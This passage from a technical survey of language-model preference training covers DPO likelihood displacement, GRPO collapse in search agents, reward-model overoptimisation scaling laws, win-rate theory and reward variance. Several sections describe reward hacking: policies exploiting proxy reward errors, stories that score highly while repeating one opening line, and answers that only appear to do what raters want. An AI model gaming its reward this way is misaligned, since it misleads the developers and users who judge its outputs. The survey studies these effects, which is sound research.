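Some of these gains depend on very few questions. The 3B model gained 12.5 points on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, by answering five more correctly, while its scores on two much larger sets fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points. The log-probability measurements support the mechanism more strongly than the benchmark averages support the repair.

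GRPO samples its answers from the current model or a very recent version, so on-policy training doesn't remove the problem. Penalising errors can also narrow what the model tries. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that penalising an error raises the probability of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so valid but less likely lines of reasoning gain little.

### Collapse in search agents

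The effect is more severe in search agents, models that query a search engine, read the results and then answer. Researchers had already found that GRPO training of these agents often collapses. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the log-probability of correct answers through such runs.

The model's probability of giving correct answers stayed nearly constant at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, it declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, it dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and the reward began to fall. Anyone watching only the reward would have missed roughly 60 steps of warning. When the researchers tested single updates at steps 120 to 140, the correct answers became less likely on more than half the questions.

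One cause is that correct and wrong attempts often begin the same way. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts started with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt. Penalising the whole attempt therefore made a useful first search less likely. The search results also contain text unlike the model's own, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next. The researchers describe a "death spiral", in which the penalties become more disruptive as answers become less probable, and then lower the probabilities further.

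The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when an action in a correct attempt loses probability, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the loss. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, training with ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. With a weak penalty it collapsed at around step 220, and with a strong one training was still normal at step 500. This supports the claim that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, but a penalty that limits how far the policy moves could also prevent exploding gradients that have other causes.

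Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 48.0% for the 7B base model and 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version, compared with 35.0% and 39.6% for an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse. The comparison is only approximate because the earlier study allowed up to four turns instead of three.

### Do rejected answers help later in training?

Ren and Sutherland's analysis and the GRPO experiments both examine individual updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that an effect seen in one update may not persist, because the model changes and the updates on preferred answers interact with those on rejected ones.

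They start from the end of training. They collect the final model's answers to held-out prompts, then go back to each checkpoint and measure whether the next update moves the model towards those answers. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the loss on the final answers and $\mathcal{L}$ one part of the training loss. The score is

$$\delta=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L},$$

and a positive value means that this part of the loss moves the model towards its eventual answers. Gradients add up, so the researchers can score the preferred and rejected halves of DPO separately.

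They applied this to Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On prompts similar to the training data, the preferred answers contributed most to moving the model towards its final answers throughout training. On HH-RLHF prompts, which the model had not trained on, the preferred answers moved it towards its final answers early in training and the rejected answers did so later. The rejected answers had a similar late effect on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers suggest that rejected answers may help DPO generalise to new prompts.

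That interpretation needs some caution because the final answers came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Squeezing also strengthens the most likely tokens, so harmful squeezing might produce a positive late score too. The researchers found that the win rate fell when they removed either the rejected half early or the preferred half late, so both halves can help even when their scores are negative. But neither test removed the rejected half late, when it is supposed to help generalisation.

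Their modified DPO provides more direct evidence. It starts with all the weight on the preferred answers and gradually shifts it to the rejected ones. This schedule improved AlpacaEval win rates over three training runs per model. But it also changes early training, so the late emphasis on rejected answers may not explain the gain.

In PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and in GRPO, by contrast, correct or high-reward answers moved the model towards its final answers, while low-reward ones consistently pulled it away. Wang and colleagues think this pull may keep the model exploring alternatives, which would help explain why learning only from correct answers did worse in the mathematics experiments.

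Researchers give conflicting advice about the later stages of DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing becomes stronger as rejected answers become less likely, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the updates on rejected answers when this happens. The schedule of Wang and colleagues strengthens those updates instead. Comparing the two methods directly, from the same starting model, would be more informative than testing either one against ordinary DPO again.

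### Competing explanations and repairs

Cho and colleagues point out that the logarithm gives rejected answers too much influence. Halving a rejected answer's probability from 1% to 0.5% widens the margin as much as doubling a preferred answer's from 40% to 80%, so training can greatly reduce the loss by changing the probabilities of answers the model would almost never give. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the answers to reduce how strongly training pushes down their probabilities.

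Another approach is to give the two answers different weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that many preference losses produce the same two update directions and differ only in how strongly they apply each. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights on the preferred and rejected answers. With the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ from the previous discussion, and a positive inner product, a small step lowers the rejected answer without lowering the preferred one if

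$$\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\|g_l\|^2}\le\frac{d_l}{d_w}\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}.$$

DPO always uses a ratio of 1. In the earlier example, with $g_w=(1,1)$ and $g_l=(3,1)$, training raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's only if the ratio is between 0.4 and 0.5, so DPO lowers both. At 0.45, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by +0.2 and the rejected answer's by −0.5. The range is narrow because the two gradients point in similar directions. The proposed repair adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio within this range, and its developers report better benchmark results in several settings.

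*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Ordinary training shrinks the model's errors fastest in the most curved directions. Training against an answer reverses the updates, so errors grow fastest in those directions. The paper's method, logits-SAM, counteracts this growth by computing each gradient after slightly shifting the output layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss. It adds only 2% to 3% to training time.

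With logits-SAM, Pythia 2.8B's win rate against the preferred answers in HH-RLHF rose from 56.4% to 60.5%. The result depends heavily on the size of the shift. On Reddit summaries, the best setting raised the win rate against the preferred summaries from 34.8% with ordinary DPO to 36.6%, but a shift ten times smaller lowered it to 34.0% and one ten times larger lowered it to 29.9%.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma 2B IT:

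| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

On the test prompts, logits-SAM led to only about three more refusals than ordinary DPO. More interestingly, ordinary DPO did little damage. Razin and colleagues saw refusals on the training prompts fall much further, to 54.8%, and had to filter out most of the pairs to prevent it, whereas here removing half was enough. Their very large learning rate probably explains much of the difference.

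Likelihood displacement can also happen without squeezing, when the gradients of the two answers overlap, although Luo and colleagues treat displacement and squeezing as the same effect. Logits-SAM is designed to address squeezing and the adjusted weights to address overlap, so the success of either method doesn't rule out the other explanation.

The outlier-token explanation described earlier is harder to reconcile with squeezing. If a few tokens cause most of the fall in a preferred answer's probability, a repair should target those tokens. Under squeezing, however, most of the unlikely tokens should become less probable. Per-token log-probabilities at successive checkpoints would show which pattern is more common.

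*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other functions of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The paper proves that avoiding displacement requires a function whose lowest point is at a ratio of one or more. Otherwise the function is lowest when an answer has lost probability. Meeting this condition may not be sufficient, and the result concerns the optimum, which DPO often doesn't come close to reaching. In experiments, mostly on one model and dataset, models trained with the resulting loss showed less displacement and performed about as well as DPO models on standard benchmarks.

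Protecting the preferred answers, even completely, may not protect the model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with an added supervised term. The rejected answers' implicit reward fell to −14.2, while that of the preferred answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. The preferred answers were barely displaced, yet the model still lost ability on some tasks.

The same paper cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original method after a correction for the number of comparisons. So a gain of a few points over DPO in a single study, often with a newly tuned setting, is weak evidence that a fix will work elsewhere.

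## When does more preference training make the answers worse?

During preference training, a model's answers often improve for a while and then get worse, even though the training objective keeps improving.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the first extensive measurements of this in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the gold reward model introduced earlier, because human judgements for so many measurements would have cost too much.

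### The rise and fall of the gold score

The researchers used a six-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human comparisons, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and recorded the gold score during training. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

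They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

$$R'(d)=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative, so the gold score is highest at $d^*$, where the gain is $b\,d^*$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. If a better proxy lowers $b$ to 0.4, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 20 and the gain rises to 1.79. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed.

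The formula also shows how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. At $k$ times the best distance, the policy keeps a fraction $k(1-\log k)$ of the peak gain. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the gain, going twice as far keeps 61%, and going 2.72 times as far keeps none. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less than stopping late by the same factor. The curve is unreliable very close to the start, where its slope approaches infinity.

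Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the gain followed $d(a-bd)$. They chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they checked it at $n=60{,}000$.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy's answers become less like the ones the proxy learned from. Random errors cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

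In these experiments, a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, so developers could have got the same gold score by ending an unpenalised run sooner. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### The same decline without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO in their 2024 study of overoptimisation, even though DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, and tried seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). SLiC's loss on a pair drops to zero once the margin is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

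Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With a small $\beta$, which lets the model move far, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. Training on the rest of the data made those models worse, even though they had seen each preference pair at most once. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so some may have peaked even earlier.

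The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. A length penalty did not remove the decline, so the models were not merely learning to write longer summaries.

The formula from the gold-model experiments fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula did. The data are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but much weaker evidence for this particular formula.

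Neither the loss nor reward accuracy predicted win rate among models of the same size, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have had no particular reason to expect it to write the best summaries.

The researchers think the cause is the loose target described earlier, which lets probability move to answers outside the data. They demonstrated this with a small network that generates short sequences by choosing among three actions at each step. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence from a single preference pair, then trained it on that pair with each of the three losses. All three still moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

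### When ranking accuracy and win rate diverge

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data and GPT-4 judged the answers. Both measures rose early in training. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

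The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Ordinary overfitting would make that loss rise, but here the model was still getting better at the task in the loss function, on pairs it had never seen, while its own answers got worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues instead that DPO's problem is overfitting to the training data, and that DPO doesn't suffer from reward overoptimisation because it never uses a reward model. Overfitting probably does occur in longer runs.

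To vary how strongly the reference model influences training, Chen and colleagues added a factor $\gamma$ to the loss. With $s$ and $c$ as defined earlier (how strongly the current model favours the preferred answer, and how strongly the reference model favours the rejected one), the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s+\gamma c)\big).$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DPO. For a pair with $c=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor has these effects:

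| $\gamma$ | Loss before training | Weight of the pair at the start | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.127 |

In every row, $s$ has to rise by 10 before the ranking is correct. Training pushes harder on the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly when $\gamma$ is small, and mostly leaves them unchanged when it is large. The researchers trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when $\gamma$ was large, and also when training had not changed the weights much.

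Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. Their experiments don't test this directly, and they used one model family and one dataset. A weaker reference term also doesn't always harm the answers. HyPO, described earlier, ignores the reference model's preference only on the pairs that model ranks wrongly, and its win rates were higher than DPO's.

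### Why win rate has a special status

Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath, who had worked on the ranking study, later asked in *Preference learning made easy* which evaluation measures preference data can justify. They set two conditions for a score that compares a model with a fixed opponent.

One condition, on preferences, applies when there is only one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer to it. The score must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the model's answer. The other condition, on frequency, is that if a model behaves like model 1 for 30% of the time and like model 2 for the other 70%, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

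The proof is short. Any model is a mixture of simpler models that each always give one answer. Applying the frequency condition to the prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers breaks the score into contests between two fixed answers, and the preference condition gives the value of each contest. The score must therefore be

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\;h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

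where $p(x)$ is the frequency of each prompt and $\pi_0$ is the opponent. With $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy fail the frequency condition, because they ignore how often the model would write each answer.

The theorem doesn't determine $h$, and the choice of $h$ can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the rest. The second has the higher ordinary win rate, 62.5%. With $h(p)=\log p$, which penalises poor results more heavily, the first model scores higher, at −0.51 compared with −0.63.

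The frequency condition also gives rare failures little weight, even when they are serious. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies loses at most 0.1 percentage points of ordinary win rate. A developer who cares about such failures has good reason to reject the condition, or at least to measure them separately.

### A lower DPO loss with worse answers

Zhang and Ranganath show that training can lower the DPO loss without raising any form of win rate. This happens partly because DPO trains on recorded answers, so the model can shift probability to worse answers outside the data.

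The problem remains even with fresh answers and perfectly accurate labels. Their counterexample has three possible answers to one prompt, A, B and C. 90% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so Bradley–Terry implies that 93% prefer A to C. The opponent is the starting model, $\beta$ is 1 and a tie counts as half a win. Suppose training passes through the two checkpoints below.

| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence from start |
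|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.638 | 71% | 0.863 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.588 | 69% | 0.874 |

Although the loss falls between the checkpoints, the win rate also falls and the model moves further from where it started. The later model is worse on both quantities the RLHF objective is supposed to balance.

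The comparison between B and C explains most of what goes wrong. The model's implied prediction comes from dividing each answer's probability by its starting value. At the earlier checkpoint, this gives 0.86 for B and 0.025 for C, so the predicted share of raters who prefer B is $0.86/(0.86+0.025)$, or 97%. At the later checkpoint, the predicted share is 15%. The true share is 60%. The loss on this comparison is higher at the earlier checkpoint (1.44) than at the later one (1.22) because the earlier prediction is overconfident, even though the earlier model almost always avoids the worst answer. The DPO loss measures how accurately the model predicts raters' votes, while the win rate depends only on which answers the model gives.

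In theory, training directly on win rate would restore the link between training loss and win rate. RLHF is one form of this, if Bradley–Terry holds and we ignore the KL penalty. In practice, the training often fails. Zhang and Ranganath tried many such objectives on Pythia 2.8B with HH-RLHF data, and the resulting win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Some runs trained on the same judge that later computed the win rate, so they had no proxy error, yet one scored only 35%. Across the objectives, a better training loss still tended to go with a higher win rate, unlike in DPO.

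### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in newer models and with other methods. *RePO* (2025) reports that win rates for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B rose and then fell on two benchmarks of general instructions. The 2022 formula fitted these win rates with the average margin in place of $d$. Using the margin is convenient because training software already records it, but developers still need win rates from several models to find the peak.

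*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how much researchers can miss by testing only the finished model. The models are Pythia 1B summarisers. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the GRPO method described earlier. SignCert-PO, the paper's own method, gives some answers less weight to make training less sensitive to reward-model errors.

| Method | Best win rate during training | Win rate at the end |
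|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Dr. GRPO beat DPO at its best checkpoint, but its finished models performed very badly. The DPO figures are for the best of several settings of $\beta$, so other settings may have declined more.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tries to reduce the decline with importance sampling, which corrects for the use of recorded answers by giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, the corrected DPO showed no overoptimisation over two epochs with weak regularisation, and it stayed closer to the reference model. However, the correction can only reweight answers in the dataset, so it gives no direct information about others.

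Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge model labels them. The policies wrote short stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. One 4-billion-parameter policy reached 803 points, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the standard scale, this gap means the gold model would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. Generating new answers during training therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The average drop from peak to finish was 60 points with judges that gave only a verdict and 130 with judges that reasoned first.

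A smaller $\beta$ helped in this study. The highest gold rating was below 400 with $\beta=0.1$ and above 1,100 with $\beta=0.002$. That seems to contradict the 2024 results, where a small $\beta$ led to an early peak and a decline. Training on new answers at every step may make it safer to move far from the reference model. But the $\beta$ comparison covered only about 260 steps, so the runs with a small $\beta$ may have ended before any decline.

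The effect of model size is just as inconsistent. In the 2022 experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the 2024 experiments, larger models were more resistant to this decline. In the story-writing study, with a reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130, the 4B policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. That study measured training steps, not KL divergence, so the larger policies may just have moved away from their starting point faster. A developer can't safely reuse one model's stopping point for another.

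### How far can a given amount of data take a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then limits the gain of any policy within KL divergence $K$ of its starting point to

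$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The limit is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural unit: even with a perfect reward model, the gain can grow no faster than that.

The amount of preference data also limits how far training can usefully move the model. With $M$ comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the useful KL budget grows only as $\log M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and would therefore justify only about twice the KL divergence.

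The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but $\log M$ alone explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two formulas. It does rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the rule is still a guess for DPO and reinforcement learning.

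### Win rate is also a proxy

The theorem about win rate concerns the judge's preferences. In nearly all the experiments above, the judge was another model, with the biases mentioned earlier. Human judges don't fully solve this problem. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and a gold model trained on such labels can't reveal the difference.

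In the story-writing study, for example, Raychev and colleagues compared policies trained by the two kinds of judge, each at its highest gold rating. The gold model rated the policies from verdict-only judges 135 points higher in one setting and 269 in another, which on the standard scale corresponds to win rates of about 68% and 82%. A different model compared 40 pairs of stories from each setting and preferred those policies in 17 and 25 pairs, a total of 42 out of 80, which is indistinguishable from chance. The sample is small, but it should have been enough to show an advantage as large as the one in the gold ratings.

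In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line. No form of win rate can penalise this, because it scores each story separately and averages the results, as the theorem's frequency condition requires. A policy that always produced its best story would get the maximum score, although users would soon notice the repetition.

### Choosing a checkpoint

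Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss. They also suggest that the mismatch between the two explains why developers often get good results by stopping after one epoch, long before any sign of overfitting. The 2024 experiments are a reason to test much earlier than that, with several checkpoints in the first quarter of the epoch. For methods that optimise win rate directly, Zhang and Ranganath suggest running several random seeds because training is erratic.

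Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also introduces an error. A win rate from 500 answers has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Developers can avoid reporting this inflated figure by retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. If they use a different judge for the retest, preferably people, they also learn whether the improvement was specific to the first judge.

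## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor guide to which of the decent ones will train the best policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the usual test. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

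Accuracy leaves out two things that matter in training. It depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, but the training algorithm uses the size of the difference. Benchmarks also measure accuracy on answers from a mix of other models, while in training the reward model scores whatever the policy writes.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the size of the difference in reward between answers doesn't matter, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best one. Accuracy predicts results well here. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

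### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a second property, reward variance. It measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the current policy would write to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

We can estimate the variance of the scores by drawing many pairs of answers from the policy, averaging the squared difference between the two scores in each pair, and halving the result.

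As with GRPO, training depends on how far each answer's score lies from the average. If all the likely answers score about the same, training gets almost no signal, because the objective is nearly flat and small changes to the model's parameters hardly alter the expected reward.

A flat start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, since the slope could steepen quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also limits how fast the slope can change. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

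$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the parameters affect the model's token scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy.

Low variance in a reward model's scores guarantees slow training, but high variance isn't enough to make training useful. Random scores, for example, would have high variance, but the policy would learn nothing from them.

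Scaling up the rewards isn't a real remedy for low reward variance. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance 100-fold, but training estimates the slope from a few sampled answers, and larger rewards also magnify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern of results.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while their variance depends on how spread out they are, so a reward model can have one without the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. They also prove that training with another reward model raises it by the same amount quickly, even though that model orders almost every pair wrongly when there are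 many possible answers.

An invented example with three answers shows how this can happen:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one in a million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly. The inaccurate one orders only B and C correctly, so its accuracy is 33%. But the policy almost never writes A, so the speed of training depends on the gap $\delta$ between the scores of B and C, which is 0.01 with the accurate model and 0.5 with the inaccurate one.

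Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, and let $p$ be the probability of B. Training then raises $p$ at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2\delta$, so the time $p$ takes to reach a given value is proportional to $1/\delta$. B's probability reaches 0.5 after about 6.5 units of time with the inaccurate model and after about 326 with the accurate one. By then, the average true reward has risen from 0.16 to 0.40 in both cases. Given unlimited time, the accurate model would lead the policy to A, while the inaccurate one would leave it at B.

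The result reverses if the policy starts with a probability of 0.2 for A and one in a million for B. The accurate reward model now scores the two likely answers, A and C, a full point apart, so the policy improves quickly. The inaccurate one scores C above A, so at first it makes the policy worse. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that either of two reward models can be far better than the other, depending on the policy they train.

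The theorems that compare reward models assume a tabular policy, like the one in the example. Changing one answer's number in such a policy doesn't change the others, as it would in a real network. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but it also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

### Testing accuracy and variance separately

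To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They built five proxies from its labels, using different shares of answers written by the policy. For a sixth, they multiplied ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which lowers the variance but doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked. All the rewards were on a common scale.

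| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

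The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Training on a proxy also worked better than training directly on the true reward for the first couple of epochs. This fits the theory, because the true reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained proxies.

The proxies lost their early lead with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell, the same overoptimisation as in the gold-model experiments. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward while moving the policy less far from its starting point.

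The next table shows how closely each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch, in the main experiment and three variations. The last column averages variance with accuracy, measured both on-policy and off-policy.

| Policy | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
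| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

One of the four correlations for variance is 0.83, and the other three are much weaker. The trained proxies in the last row all had similar variances, so any correlation with variance would be hard to detect.

These correlations are also fragile because each is based on only six reward models. Among the five trained proxies for Pythia 2.8B, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so they can't show which of the two matters. Only the sixth model separates them, and it is highly artificial. It shrinks the rewards on half the prompts, which is much like removing those prompts from training. The experiment confirms that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow, but it doesn't show how often this happens with reward models people actually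 use.

The evidence against relying on off-policy accuracy is more useful in practice. Of the five proxies, the one trained only on other models' answers had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor at training models and tended to cause reward hacking.

### Different policies, different reward models

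Razin and colleagues then tested four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on policies of up to about 3 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, for four of the policies. Its second column gives each reward model's score on the original *RewardBench*.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
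|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best results for only two of these four policies. Some of the differences may not be stable, since RM-Tulu's lead on the fine-tuned Llama disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with GRPO. But on Pythia 1B, GRM-Gemma came first again in the repeated test, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score came last.

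RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough to ensure a large gain in true reward. It had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training. On Pythia 1B, that score rose by 0.474, but the true reward rose by only 0.108, the smallest gain among the four reward models.

### How a wrong reward can help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found another reason training on the true reward can be slow. Training pushes an answer up by its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, so a common, mediocre answer can gain far more probability than a rare, excellent one.

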